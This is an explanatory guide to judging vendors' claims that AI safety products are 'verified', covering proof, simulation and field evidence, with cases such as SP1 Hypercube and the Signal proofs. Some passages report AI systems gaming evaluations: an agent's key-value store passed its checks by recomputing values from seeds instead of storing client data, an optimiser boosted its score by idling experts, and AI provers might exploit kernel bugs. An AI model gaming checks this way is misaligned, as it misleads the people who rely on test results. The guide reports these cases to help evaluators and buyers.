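# How to evaluate a claim that an AI safety product has been verified

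## What "verified" can mean

An AI safety product is a technology that a vendor sells to prevent harm, either by keeping an AI system safe or by using AI as a safety device. The first kind includes output filters, which screen a chatbot's replies and block the harmful ones. It also includes rule checkers, which sit between an AI agent (a program that takes actions such as issuing payments or editing files) and the agent's tools, and stop any action that breaks the company's rules. The second kind includes collision avoidance in cars and scanners that look for weapons at school entrances.

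Vendors of both sorts call their products "verified", which usually means that somebody compared the product with something else and found that the two agreed. The product may have been compared with a page of logical formulas, a set of expected results in a simulator, or a record of what happened at a real school gate over a month. A buyer, however, will naturally take "verified" to mean that somebody checked the product and found it safe.

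The cloud computing company Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a feature called Automated Reasoning checks, which examines the output of AI models for invented facts and policy breaches. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) credits the feature with "formal verification techniques", "mathematical rigor" and "up to 99% accuracy". A proof either succeeds or fails, so it has no accuracy percentage. Such a figure comes from running a product on a set of examples and counting the right answers, and it depends on which examples were chosen and who decided what counted as right. Both descriptions can be true of different steps in the same feature, but rigour in one step does not make the other rigorous. AWS's documentation also states that the checks support only US English and run in "detect mode only", returning findings without blocking anything. A bank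 that wants to stop bad replies must therefore build the blocking itself, which is not clear from the phrase "formal verification".

### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification from validation, though everyday speech often treats them as the same thing. In 1984, the American software engineer Barry Boehm attached a question to each, and GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats them. The question for validation is "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification is "am I building the product right?" Suppose the specification for a weapons scanner, a written statement of what the product must do, requires it to detect handguns and rifles. If the scanner detects both, the manufacturer has built the product right, but it is still the wrong product for a school whose last three incidents involved knives.

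*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a synthesis of research priorities from a conference with more than 100 participants, keeps Boehm's division. Its glossary defines validation as ensuring that both the specification and the final system meet the needs of the user, the developer or society, and verification as "providing qualitative or quantitative justifications or guarantees that a system meets its specification". The definition of verification is broad. A reviewer's written opinion could count as a qualitative justification, so a vendor might call a product verified under it based only on such an opinion.

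NIST's *Outline* (2025), a first sketch of a testing standard by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes its definitions of verification and validation from ISO 9000, the international family of quality standards. Verification establishes that what the developers produced meets the requirements they started from, while validation establishes that it meets the requirements of a particular use. NIST adds that only validation requires knowledge of the use case, the context and the organisation. A vendor can therefore verify a product before it has any customers, but it must know about a particular hospital to validate the product for use there.

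Other sources use these words differently. An older definition from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional body, describes software validation as determining whether a program satisfies its specified requirements, which is close to what NIST calls verification. People who build simulators use "validating the simulator" to mean checking that it resembles the real world closely enough for its purpose, so a brochure that mentions "validated simulation" may describe a check on the simulator and none on the product. Song and colleagues acknowledge that different authors use non-equivalent definitions. The definitions were still unsettled in August 2026, when NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and invited comments on the definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. A buyer cannot settle the vocabulary,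 so it is more useful to find out what the vendor compared with what.

### The three gaps

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, September 2026) provides a notation for that comparison. The paper is about software that AI coding agents produce, but the notation works for any code, whoever wrote it. It has six parts, illustrated below with a rule checker for an AI agent that handles refunds in an online shop.

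- **P**, the product: the checker's code and settings.
- **R**, the requirements, which is the specification under another name: "no refund above $500 without a manager's approval".
- **M**, the environment model: the assumptions that a check makes about the world the product runs in. Here they are that every refund passes through the shop's payment system, and that it may be in dollars or euros. (The word "model" has nothing to do with AI models, meaning learned systems such as neural networks.)
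- **E**, the evaluator: the procedure that decides whether to accept the product, such as a code review, a set of tests or a machine-checked proof.
- **I**, the intent: what the responsible people want. The shop's managers do not want the agent to give away large sums unsupervised.
- **W**, the world: the shop as it is, with its staff, customers and software.

A successful check then has the form

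E(P, R, M) = pass

The verdict depends on the product, the specification and the environment model. The buyer wants to know whether the checker (P) will do what the managers want (I) in the shop they actually run (W), but neither I nor W appears in the formula.

The requirement gap is the difference between R and I. Suppose a customer of the imagined shop complains three times about one order and collects three refunds of $400. Each refund obeys the rule, but the managers are furious. Krentsel and colleagues cite a real case involving AI models that divide their work among many sub-networks, known as experts. An automated optimiser meant to balance the load among the experts improved its score by sending some of them no work. The objective did not require it to use every expert. Ambiguity can create the same gap, since "prioritize VIP traffic" may mean different things to a networking team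 and a billing team. Conflicting written requirements or a change of mind can also create it.

The model gap lies between M and W. Suppose the shop's agent can also issue store credit through a second system, which the checker never sees. The $500 limit doesn't apply to that credit, even though the checker itself passed every check. M includes assumptions about the conditions in which the product runs and about the tools used to check it. For example, Krentsel and colleagues mention a test that replaces an outside service with a stand-in that lacks the real service's limits on request rates. Assumptions also go out of date. A program may pass its checks and run correctly until a driver update reduces the memory available to it.

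An evaluation gap exists when the evaluator passes a product that breaks its own specification within the environment model. Suppose the refund checker compares only the numbers, not the currencies, and lets through a refund of 490 euros, worth more than $500 that day. The testers missed the fault because they tried only dollars, although the environment model includes euros. Krentsel and colleagues cite a measured case from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which AI systems repair real faults in software. OpenAI removed tasks with vague descriptions or faulty tests and released the rest as SWE-bench Verified. Even on this screened set, 7.8% of the repairs that the benchmark counted as correct failed the software developers' own tests. "Verified" in the name refers only to the screening of the tasks.

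Formal verification addresses the evaluation gap. It is a mathematical proof that an artefact meets a formal specification (one in a logical language that a machine can check) in every case the environment model allows. Such a proof establishes a statement of this form:

for every execution x that M allows, the behaviour of P in x satisfies R

Tests check only a sample of executions, so they may miss the euro refund. A proof must cover every execution, so it cannot succeed if the euro refund breaks the rule. This guarantee requires a sound proof method, meaning one that cannot prove a false statement. It also requires a correct trusted base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not prove, such as definitions, assumptions, the proof checker and the description of the hardware.

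The requirement gap and the model gap remain, because neither I nor W appears in the proved statement or in the formula. The vendor could add store credit to M and redo the proof, which would then cover more of the shop. But someone would still have to check whether the larger M matches the shop, and any formal description of the world is just another environment model. Writing all of I into R doesn't solve the problem either. People can often judge a concrete behaviour without being able to state the rule behind their judgement, as Krentsel and colleagues argue, and they discover part of what they want only when they see the product at work. Listing all their judgements would also require listing every situation, which leads back to the model gap.

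This argument is about open and changing settings and is not a theorem. Proofs can still help narrow the two gaps they cannot close. Writing R and M in logic makes people state their assumptions, and counterexamples found along the way can reveal what they forgot. The danger is that a sound proof that starts from a wrong specification "certifies the wrong thing, persuasively", as Krentsel and colleagues put it.

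*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) draws much the same division from older work on requirements. It defines development as correct when (1) the program satisfies the specification and (2) the specification, together with the assumptions about the environment, entails what the stakeholders require. Checking a program against its specification shows only whether the first condition holds.

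The names differ between these works, though, which can easily confuse readers. Sion and April call the mismatch between program and specification the conformance gap. They use "evaluation gap" only for the probability that a program passes the tests its builder could see, minus the probability that it passes hidden tests of the same specification. Policy writers use the phrase more loosely. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, says that evaluations often fail to predict how AI performs in the real world. In the notation above, much of that would be a model gap.

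### The key-value store and the adder

The requirement and model gaps can cause problems even when the evaluator makes no mistake. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write key-value stores from scratch. A key-value store is a simple database in which a client saves a value under a key and later uses the key to retrieve it. The researchers chose it partly because its correctness is easy to state. A read must return exactly the bytes that the client last wrote under that key, or get(k) = last_put(k). They considered this check simple enough that an agent could not pass off sham improvements as real. Some of the researchers also worked on the gap framework.

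The agents worked in a loop, writing a version, testing it for correctness and speed, and revising it. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput (operations per second) jumped roughly sixfold, and the new version passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the gain, opened the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handles reads. The test data came from YCSB, a benchmark for such databases, which computes each value from the key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this pattern, so its program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recomputed the value at every read.

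Liu and colleagues print a sample specification, not necessarily the one from that run, that shows what such a trick can gain. It sets 250 million keys, values of 100 bytes each and a memory budget of 8 gigabytes. The values alone take up 25 gigabytes and would spill over onto slower storage, while the seeds take up 4 gigabytes and fit in memory.

P returned the right bytes for the values in M, which were all values that the benchmark computes. A proof under the same M would have succeeded, as the tests did, but a customer who put invoices into the store would have lost them. Krentsel and colleagues diagnose a requirement gap, because R omitted the requirement that the store keep what clients supply, and a model gap, because real clients send values that no formula predicts.

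The first half of that diagnosis is debatable. If M had included arbitrary values, the plain rule about reads would have exposed the trick without any new requirement, because a program cannot return unpredictable bytes that it has not stored somewhere. Krentsel and colleagues still treat the repairs as separate, and Liu and colleagues recommend both better data, with hidden randomness in the test values, and additional checks, such as whether the store recovers its contents after a restart.

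The same project produced another shortcut on a recording of traffic from Meta's caching system, where the keys are densely packed whole numbers. The agent's program used each key directly as a storage position and skipped the usual step of scattering keys across memory. With text keys or widely spaced numbers, entries would collide and reads would silently return wrong results. Liu and colleagues accept the design as legitimate specialisation if the customer will use dense whole-number keys and the specification says so. Stating the assumption doesn't change the code, but it makes the assumption part of the operating conditions, the stated range of places, users, inputs and loads for which the vendor makes its claim. A buyer can then compare it with their own data. If the assumption isn't stated, it will come to light only when a customer uses text keys.

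All three gaps can close if the claim is small enough. Krentsel and colleagues use the example of an 8-bit adder, a circuit that takes two whole numbers x and y between 0 and 255 and returns (x + y) mod 256, the remainder after division by 256. Inputs of 200 and 100 give 44. If the intent is only that the circuit has this property, R can state it exactly. M can contain all 256 × 256 = 65,536 pairs of inputs, together with fixed rules of Boolean logic for the circuit. A proof closes the evaluation gap, and so would testing every pair, which a computer can do.

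The result covers only the adder's arithmetic. Verifying the chip's timing, power draw, or behavior in heat or after a fault would require additions to R and M for each property, and those additions may introduce new gaps.

Most AI safety products are much harder to verify than the adder. Nobody can list every sentence an output filter will receive, people disagree about which sentences are harmful, and NIST holds that formal verification of large AI models is not generally achievable. Some components are much simpler. The refund checker's comparison of an amount with a limit is hardly more complicated than the adder, and a vendor could prove it correct. But the claim becomes misleading if the vendor's brochure then calls the whole checker, or even the agent, "verified".

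### Three kinds of check

Vendors rest the word on three main kinds of check, alone or in combination.

| Kind of check | What the checker compares | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof against a specification | The code, or a mathematical description of it, with a formal specification, across every case in the environment model | No case in the environment model breaks the specification, if the trusted base is correct | Whether the specification matches the intent (requirement gap) and the environment model matches the world (model gap) |
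| Test in simulation | The product's behaviour in chosen simulated situations with the results the testers expect | The product behaved as expected in those situations | Situations nobody tried (evaluation gap), differences between simulator and world (model gap), omissions in the specification (requirement gap) |
| Measurement in the real environment | The product's output in use with ground truth, an independent record of what really happened | How often the product was right in that place and period, within the error of the sample | Rare events, other places and later dates, and whether the score reflects what people need (requirement gap) |

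The rows can't be ranked on one scale, because methods that come closer to the real world tend to cover fewer cases. Krentsel and colleagues describe a sequence of evaluators that runs from a rough calculation through simulators to the real system, and each step is more realistic and takes more resources. A proof covers every case in the environment model, a simulator covers the cases somebody thought to stage, and measurement in use covers only what happened during the recording.

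Proof, simulation and road records can all help verify a car's collision avoidance system. A proof can establish that the control software never commands acceleration while the obstacle signal is on, for every combination of inputs, which no amount of driving could show. It does not establish that the camera will recognise a child in the rain. A simulator can test the system with thousands of children running out between parked cars, which nobody may try on a real street, but the results depend on how realistic the simulated rain and children are. Records from cars on the road include real rain and show how often the system brakes for a plastic bag, but they probably include very few cases of children running out.

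A simpler product may need less evidence. For the refund limit, a proof and a careful check of the shop's payment routes would provide most of it. For a weapons scanner, most of the evidence has to come from measurements at real entrances, because nobody can define in logic what a knife looks like at the bottom of a school bag.

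## How to restate a vendor's claim and sort the evidence behind it

Before weighing any evidence, a buyer should rewrite the vendor's sentence. "X is verified" becomes:

*Property A of version B was shown by method C, under assumptions D, by party E, with result F.*

For the refund checker, the full sentence might read: "The rule that no refund above $500 goes out without a manager's approval (A), in release 3.2 of the checker (B), was shown to hold by a machine-checked proof (C), assuming that every refund passes through the payment system (D), by the vendor's own engineers (E), with no step left unproved (F)." A shop manager who knows that store credit refunds bypass the payment system can now see that assumption D is false, which the word "verified" alone would not have revealed.

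### Naming the properties

Keles (2026) asks programmers for much the same thing in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. Keles is optimistic about proofs but wants people to replace the phrase "formally verified software" with "formally verifying X properties of Y", and to list what they trust, what they have proved and what they have not proved.

The argument is partly about logic. Somebody who finds a bug has shown that at least one input breaks the program, and anyone can rerun that input to check. A proof makes a claim about all inputs, so a mistake in one definition can undo it, and definitions are hard to review. The argument is also about reputation. When specialists called CompCert a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions) or seL4 a verified microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system), their colleagues assumed that the proofs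 covered something nontrivial. Other researchers had reviewed both systems at length and built on them, and both still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the volume of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. Even if that number is wrong, a small community of reviewers clearly can't vouch for everything that AI systems now prove.

A buyer should rely on the product's data sheet or contract, which has room for a list of caveats that may not fit on a brochure. Keles's list also covers properties that nobody has checked. The template leaves these out because A to F describe only the check that took place, so the buyer should ask about them separately.

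### Filling the slots

| Slot | What a blank may mean | Document that fills it |
|---|---|---|
| A. Property | Nobody wrote a specification, or the vendor checked something narrower than the advertisement suggests | Theorem statement, pass criteria in the test plan, scoring rules of the field study |
| B. Version | The evidence may concern an older release, other settings or a different AI model | Build record kept with the proof, header of the test or simulator report, configuration entries in the field log |
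| C. Method | The buyer can't tell which gaps remain open | Proof files, simulator report, field log |
| D. Assumptions | The assumptions exist, since every check has some, but the vendor has not written them down | Assumption list of the proof, description of the simulated world, places and dates in the field log |
| E. Party | The vendor probably checked its own product | Names on the report, and the contract under which they worked |
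| F. Result | The buyer can't tell what failed or remained unfinished | Output of the proof checker, counts of passes and failures, field log |

Asking these questions can greatly change a claim, even when the vendor publishes its proofs. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced proofs about SP1 Hypercube, a system that runs a program and produces cryptographic evidence that it ran correctly. The company claimed verified correctness for 62 machine instructions from RISC-V, a public standard for processors. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) compared the announcement with the proof files and found complete, correct proofs for 51 of them. For the other 11, the proofs were missing, unfinished or faulty, or excluded valid inputs.

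The property was also narrower than "correctness". The theorems state only that if SP1's internal rules accept a step, the step matches the standard, which leaves open whether SP1 can handle every step the standard allows. It couldn't. One jump instruction requires the processor to add two numbers and then set the last binary digit of the sum to zero. SP1 skipped the second part. The theorem for that instruction assumed that the sum was already a multiple of 4, which excluded the inputs where the omission matters. SP1 crashed on such inputs, and a standard set of tests exposed the fault. Gunton thinks the practical harm may be small because compilers rarely produce such jumps, but anyone reading the assumption list could have asked about the multiple-of-4 assumption.

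The version slot was blank because the proof files did not record which version of SP1 they described. Succinct fixed the jump in version 6.1.0, and Gunton did not try to update the proofs, so they do not automatically carry over to the new release. The party slot had two names. An outside firm, Nethermind, took on the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions and completed 40. Succinct took on the other 21 itself and completed 11. Succinct's instructions may have been harder, so the numbers don't show that the vendor was careless, but a buyer who reads that two companies "joined forces" would want to know which did what.

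### Telling the kinds of check apart

Vendors often describe proofs, simulations and field measurements in similar language, so it is hard to fill in the method slot from a brochure. The following procedure usually identifies the method.

1. **Ask what would have made the check fail.** For a proof, the answer is a counterexample in logic, such as "amount = 501, approval = no, verdict = allow". Nobody has to request a refund for that to count. For a simulation it is an event in the simulator, such as a virtual car hitting a virtual child. For a field measurement it is an event in the world, such as a guard finding a knife in a bag that the scanner had passed.
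2. **Ask whether somebody could have done the whole check without leaving the computer.** A vendor may answer the first question with "if the car had hit a pedestrian" and mean a simulated pedestrian. If the engineers never needed a car, the evidence is a proof or a simulation.
3. **Ask to see a failure.** A vendor who has tested seriously should have an earlier version that failed, or be able to break the product on purpose and show that the check notices.

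If the vendor can't describe any way the product could have failed the check, the check may not have been useful. Customer demonstrations and consultants' favourable opinions often have this problem.

Some evidence doesn't fit neatly into one kind. A scanner company may record a month of scans at a school and later run new software on the recordings. The buyer should label this a computer test on field data, because the bags were real but the new software has never operated at a gate, where people queue too closely or carry umbrellas. A trial in which actors carry dummy weapons through a real scanner is a physical test, but the testers chose every event, so it can't show how often the scanner will stop ordinary pupils.

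A buyer should also find out whether the expected results in a vendor's tests came from the vendor or from somebody else. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote security software that had to pass several layers of checks. Besides a proof, these included known-answer tests, which compared the program's output with published results byte for byte, and interoperability tests, which connected the program to independent software such as OpenSSH, a widely used tool for secure remote login. All of these checks can run on computers, but the interoperability tests could fail for a reason outside the project's own specification, because other people had written the software at the other end.

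Advertising phrases give a first hint of the method, though a vendor may have better evidence than its wording suggests.

| Phrase | What it usually rests on | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| "Mathematically proven" | A proof about one component, or about a simplified description of it | Which theorem, and about which file? |
| "Tested over millions of scenarios" | A simulator that varies a much smaller number of basic scenes | How many different scenes, who chose them, and how many runs failed? |
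| "99% accurate" | A score on a set of labelled examples | Which examples, who labelled them, and what were the errors? |
| "Validated on real-world data" | Recordings replayed on a computer | Has this version run at a customer's site? |
| "Certified" | A document from an outside body, sometimes about the company's procedures and not the product | What exactly does the certificate name? |

Large numbers in a vendor's claim can mislead. A simulator that combines 50 street scenes with 20 speeds, 20 distances and 50 levels of light produces a million scenarios, but if none of the 50 scenes contains a child on a scooter, none of the scenarios will either. Percentages can mislead too. If one bag in a hundred contains a weapon, a scanner that never sounds an alarm is 99% accurate even though it misses every weapon.

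### When the proof covers only a part

Many claims mix several kinds of evidence, and the strongest kind tends to end up in the headline. AWS, for example, claims both mathematical rigour and a percentage accuracy for its feature. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt*, which discusses a paper by Nadim Kobeissi on verified cryptographic libraries, describes a dividing line in every such product between the code with a machine-checked proof and everything else. The unproved part includes the compiler, the operating system and the code that connects the proved part to the rest of the application. Proving everything down to the hardware would be impractical for most projects, so leaving some parts unproved is acceptable as long as buyers can tell which parts they are.

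A buyer can find the line between what has been proved and what hasn't by following one decision through the product and filling in the template for each component it passes through. Suppose the refund checker uses a language model to extract the amount from the agent's request, then compares that amount with the limit. The vendor has proved only that the comparison is correct. If the language model reads "$4,900" as "$490", the comparison will correctly find that $490 is under the limit, and the checker will approve a $4,900 refund that is over it.

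The proof is still useful here, because it supports a conditional statement:

if the checker reads the amount and the approval correctly, it enforces the $500 limit

If everything else works as assumed, the checker can let a forbidden refund through only when it misreads a request, so it makes this error no more often than it misreads. If the vendor measured 12 misreadings in 1,000 realistic requests, it should claim an error rate of at most about 1.2% for the whole checker, with allowance for the sample size and for people who word requests to confuse the language model. The vendor should not replace that figure with "mathematically proven" in its advertisement.

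Proving every part of a system would not verify the whole either. Each SP1 theorem covers a single instruction, but customers run programs made of many instructions. Extending the proofs to a whole program requires machinery that links the steps and keeps memory consistent. In its announcement, Succinct listed both as unproved assumptions but also said that the proofs covered the "entire core". Gunton recommends that developers state a few theorems about the whole system, because readers struggle to infer how it behaves from many small ones.

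### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

A Google DeepMind project shows how much a claim can change between a paper and a headline. In November 2026, the researchers announced AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that write specifications and proofs about software, and described its use on the Signal protocol, the rules the Signal messaging app uses to encrypt messages. Signal is not an AI safety product, but the researchers documented their work well enough to fill every slot.

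The website 9to5Mac ran the headline "Google DeepMind analysis proves Signal and WhatsApp encryption is secure". Ferreira (2026), in *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, identified the protocol as what had been proved. The WIRED article quoted in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) was more careful and referred to "a number of" key guarantees and to the portions that the researchers examined.

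With the slots filled in, the claim looks like this:

*Ten security theorems about one-to-one chats (A), for a small test program built from version 0.105.4 of Signal's code library (B), were shown by machine-checked proof (C), assuming sound cryptographic building blocks and correct trusted definitions (D), by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google with their AI agents (E), with no new flaws found (F).*

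*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) names four security properties: forward secrecy, authentication, post-compromise security and handshake secrecy. Forward secrecy keeps old messages safe if a key leaks later. Post-compromise security restores protection after an attacker has had temporary access to a device. None of these properties amounts to "Signal is secure". *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab.io editorial team, 2026) lists what the researchers left out: group chats, key creation, the use of one account on several devices, and side channels, which are leaks through, for example, timing or power use.

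**The version.** EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) explains that the researchers analysed a small command-line program linked to libsignal, Signal's code library. They did not analyse all of libsignal or the apps on people's phones. They compiled the program for Linux on 64-bit ARM processors and reasoned about the resulting machine code. The advantage of a proof about machine code is that it does not depend on the compiler having translated the source correctly. The result should carry over to the Android and iOS apps only if they run the protocol code unchanged. VPNLab.io also points out that the researchers did not examine WhatsApp's software, so half of 9to5Mac's headline is unsupported.

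**The method and its assumptions.** All the proofs are in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. But they are of two types, which make very different assumptions about cryptography. A symbolic proof treats encryption as a perfect locked box. The attacker can intercept, copy, reorder and invent messages, but can learn nothing from a box without its key. A computational proof treats messages as strings of bits, and the attacker as any program with realistic computing power. It typically ends in a bound of this form:

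chance of breaking the protocol ≤ chance of breaking building block 1 + chance of breaking building block 2 + … + a tiny remainder

The building blocks are things like ciphers and signature schemes, and the bound is reassuring only if they are hard to break. The computational type is closer to real cryptography because it allows for a small chance that an attack succeeds and shows where that chance comes from.

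According to EconoTimes, the computational proofs cover confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and post-compromise security, but only against attackers with ordinary computers. A symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake (the exchange in which two devices agree on their first shared key) against a future quantum computer. A brochure's claim of "proven safe against quantum computers" would therefore rest on the symbolic proof, which is the more idealised kind.

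The paper reports about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of trusted specifications and descriptions of the processor. Press reports and publicity give other totals, and the summary attached to the announcement, Kohli and Chaudhuri's *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026), gives "over three million". The paper's figures are the ones to use. Nobody needs to read the millions of lines of proof, because the kernel checks them. The 26,000 lines matter more to a buyer. People have to read those, because the kernel can't check whether they describe Signal's goals and the processor correctly.

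Human experts reviewed every specification in the project, which is the right use of their time, but reviewers can miss errors. Symbolic Software (2026) reported a wrong rounding constant in the specification of libcrux, another cryptographic library with formal proofs. The company was in a public dispute with the library's maintainers, so it had a motive to find fault, but anyone can check the constant against the published standard.

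Google's researchers, who ran the project, are independent of Signal but not of AlphaProof Code, which the project also advertised. Google also has a messaging app that uses the protocol. DeepMind has published the proofs, so outsiders can rerun the kernel and read the specifications without relying on Google's word.

The researchers found no new flaws in the code they covered. They also put two Signal bugs, fixed long ago, back into test copies of the program, and AlphaProof Code proved that each copy violated a security theorem. A buyer should ask to see failures like these, because they show that the theorems can fail when the program is faulty. Both theorems were symbolic, however, so the exercise is weaker evidence about the computational ones, and two known bugs are a small sample of what could go wrong.

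## How to read a formal proof of software

In the Signal project, Chaudhuri and colleagues accepted a proof from their AI agents only if Lean's kernel had checked it against an approved specification, so people had to review the specifications but not the proofs. Roughly the same division of work applies to every machine-checked proof, so an auditor can learn a lot about one without following the mathematics.

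### Definitions, theorem, proof and kernel

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a logical language and checking it. Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) are two examples. A proof about software has three parts, and the refund checker's $500 limit is a simple example of all three.

The definitions describe the software:

allow(amount, approved) = yes, if amount ≤ 500 or approved = yes

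allow(amount, approved) = no, otherwise

The theorem states the property:

for every amount and every value of approved, if allow(amount, approved) = yes, then amount ≤ 500 or approved = yes

The proof shows why the theorem follows from the definitions. If approved is yes, the conclusion holds immediately. If approved is no, allow can return yes only when the amount is at most 500, so the conclusion also holds. These two cases cover every possible amount. In a real project, the definitions may describe thousands of processor instructions, and the proof is much longer.

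The kernel is the small program that checks the proof. In Lean and Rocq, a statement works like a data type in ordinary programming, such as "whole number" or "text", and a proof is an object of that type. A proof of "if A then B" is a function that takes a proof of A and returns a proof of B. If someone gives that function a proof of C instead, the kernel rejects the step, much as many programming languages reject code that multiplies a number by a name.

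People rarely write proofs in this form. They use tactics, which are commands such as "split into cases" or "simplify" that build the detailed proof. Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, explain that a Rocq tactic may use any method, including outside software, because the kernel checks the resulting proof. A faulty tactic therefore wastes time but cannot establish a false theorem.

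The same reasoning applies to the proof's author, human or AI. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to help write roughly 1.6 million lines of Rocq about xv6, a small operating system. They needed to read the theorem but not inspect the proofs, and they were heavily involved in designing the specifications.

All of this depends on the kernel being sound, and kernels have bugs. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an average of one critical bug a year in Coq. One bug, in an add-on that speeds up the kernel's calculations, let users prove "false" with a data type that had more than 255 variants. Monniaux and Boulmé considered it highly unlikely that the developers of a verified compiler would accidentally exploit such a bug in a way that also escaped inspection and testing.

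That argument is weaker for proofs by AI. A system that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may stumble on a kernel bug, just as the agent in the key-value store experiment found the pattern in its test data. According to Keles, people now discuss new Lean proofs with this possibility in mind. One defence is to run the proof through a second, independently written kernel. Disagreements between kernels expose bugs that neither would catch alone, according to a presentation from Lean (2026).

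### The trusted base, layer by layer

The kernel is only one layer of the trusted base.

| Layer | What the auditor has to trust | What a fault can do |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem statement and definitions | They express the property the buyer wants | The kernel accepts a valid proof of the wrong property |
| Axioms and hypotheses | The unproved statements are true and the conditions hold in use | A contradictory axiom makes every statement provable, and an unmet condition puts the customer outside the theorem |
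| Kernel | It accepts only valid steps | A false theorem passes |
| Translation tools | The version of the program inside the proof assistant matches the real one | The theorem describes a different program |
| Language or processor semantics (the formal description of what each instruction does) | The description is accurate | The program follows the theorem on paper and misbehaves on a computer |
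| Compiler and linked code | The compiler preserves the program's behaviour, and unproved libraries do what the proof assumes | The finished program contains a fault that the source code does not |
| Operating system | It supplies memory and data as described and keeps other programs out | The program meets a situation that the proof excluded |
| Hardware | The chip follows its description | Any proved property can fail |

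A proof about the finished binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs, removes the compiler from this list. A proof about an idealised design may omit most of the lower layers, but the product still depends on them.

An axiom is a statement that the kernel accepts without proof. Many axioms are ordinary principles of logic, but a mistake in one can make a proof worthless. Monniaux and Boulmé give the example of a programmer who means to declare a natural number n < 10 but types n < 0. No natural number is below zero, so the axiom contradicts the rest of the system. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction, including "this filter never fails".

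Axioms can also contain operating conditions that are easy to miss. Gunton found four axioms in the proofs of SP1 Hypercube. In two of them, the developers assumed that a certain memory check always succeeds, only because Lean could not work through a long loop. Gunton doesn't doubt that the check succeeds. In another, they assumed that SP1's own memory protection is off. When it is on, the rules that the proofs examine no longer force every instruction to come from the loaded program. The proofs therefore don't cover SP1 when a customer turns on this security feature.

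A hypothesis is a condition inside the theorem, such as the multiple-of-4 condition that hid the faulty SP1 jump. It limits the cases to which the theorem applies, but it cannot make the logic contradictory the way a bad axiom can.

Official descriptions of processors can contain errors too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the description adopted by RISC-V International, the body responsible for the RISC-V standard. They found a bug in it, and another in the tool that translates the description into Lean.

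A proof can also rely on a false assumption about linked code. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a small program whose proof assumes that an outside function always returns a number of at least 3, when the real function returns 0. Rocq accepts a proof that the program always returns "true", but the program returns "false" when run. Rocq's kernel checked the proof correctly, but it does not check the outside function.

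### Proofs about abstractions, source code and binaries

"We proved the software correct" can refer to three things. One is a hand-written abstraction, a simplified description of how the software should work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an example involving the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had an AI model formalise the toolkit's code in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing designs. This led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs and race conditions, which are faults that depend on the order in which concurrent operations happen.

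The method was useful because it found real bugs. But Tolmach and Klaus point out that such a run does not prove the code correct, because a proof covers only the description and specification inside the proof assistant. If the description leaves out a retry after a lost connection, the theorem does not cover it either. Programmers can also change the code later without updating the description.

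A proof about source code starts from the text the programmers wrote. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about part of Binder, a component that passes messages between programs. Tools translate its source from the programming language Rust into Lean. The theorem is that, for all byte inputs, the code that unpacks messages returns either a valid object or an error code and never panics (Rust's term for an emergency stop). The proof has no unfinished steps and one declared axiom, about the size of data types in memory. An auditor must still trust the translation tools and the compiler.

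A proof about the binary concerns the machine instructions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved properties of the exact file that the xv6 build process produced. One theorem states that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can print only that or one of a few listed errors. The theorem covers the operating system and the small programs that run on it, and it holds even if the power fails halfway.

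Keles explains that binary proofs can save work because one description of a processor covers programs written in many languages, while source-level proofs need a description of each language. But binary proofs are long. The project needed over 180 lines of proof for each of the 8,725 instructions in the xv6 kernel (an operating system's core, unrelated to a proof kernel). Few teams would have attempted this before AI could write most of the proof.

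The xv6 theorem still has limits, which the paper lists. The theorem restricts what the system may print but does not require it to print anything, so the evidence that it does print comes from running xv6. The theorem also does not prove that one program cannot read another's secrets. A buyer of a rule checker should look for the same limits, since a checker that has frozen and approves nothing still satisfies the claim "never approves a forbidden refund".

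### The Anthropic and Theorem proofs

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem used the AI model Claude to prove, at the binary level, that parts of many widely used programs do not crash. The work took a few weeks, and Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the result as evidence that AI has removed the main obstacle to formal verification, the years of expert effort it used to take.

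The project started from fuzz tests. A fuzz test sends a program huge numbers of partly random inputs and waits for a crash. Google runs a service called OSS-Fuzz that does this for open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Each test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes the input to some part of the library. A conventional fuzz test shows that the inputs tried so far caused no crash. Anthropic and Theorem kept the entry points and replaced "the inputs tried so far" with "every input":

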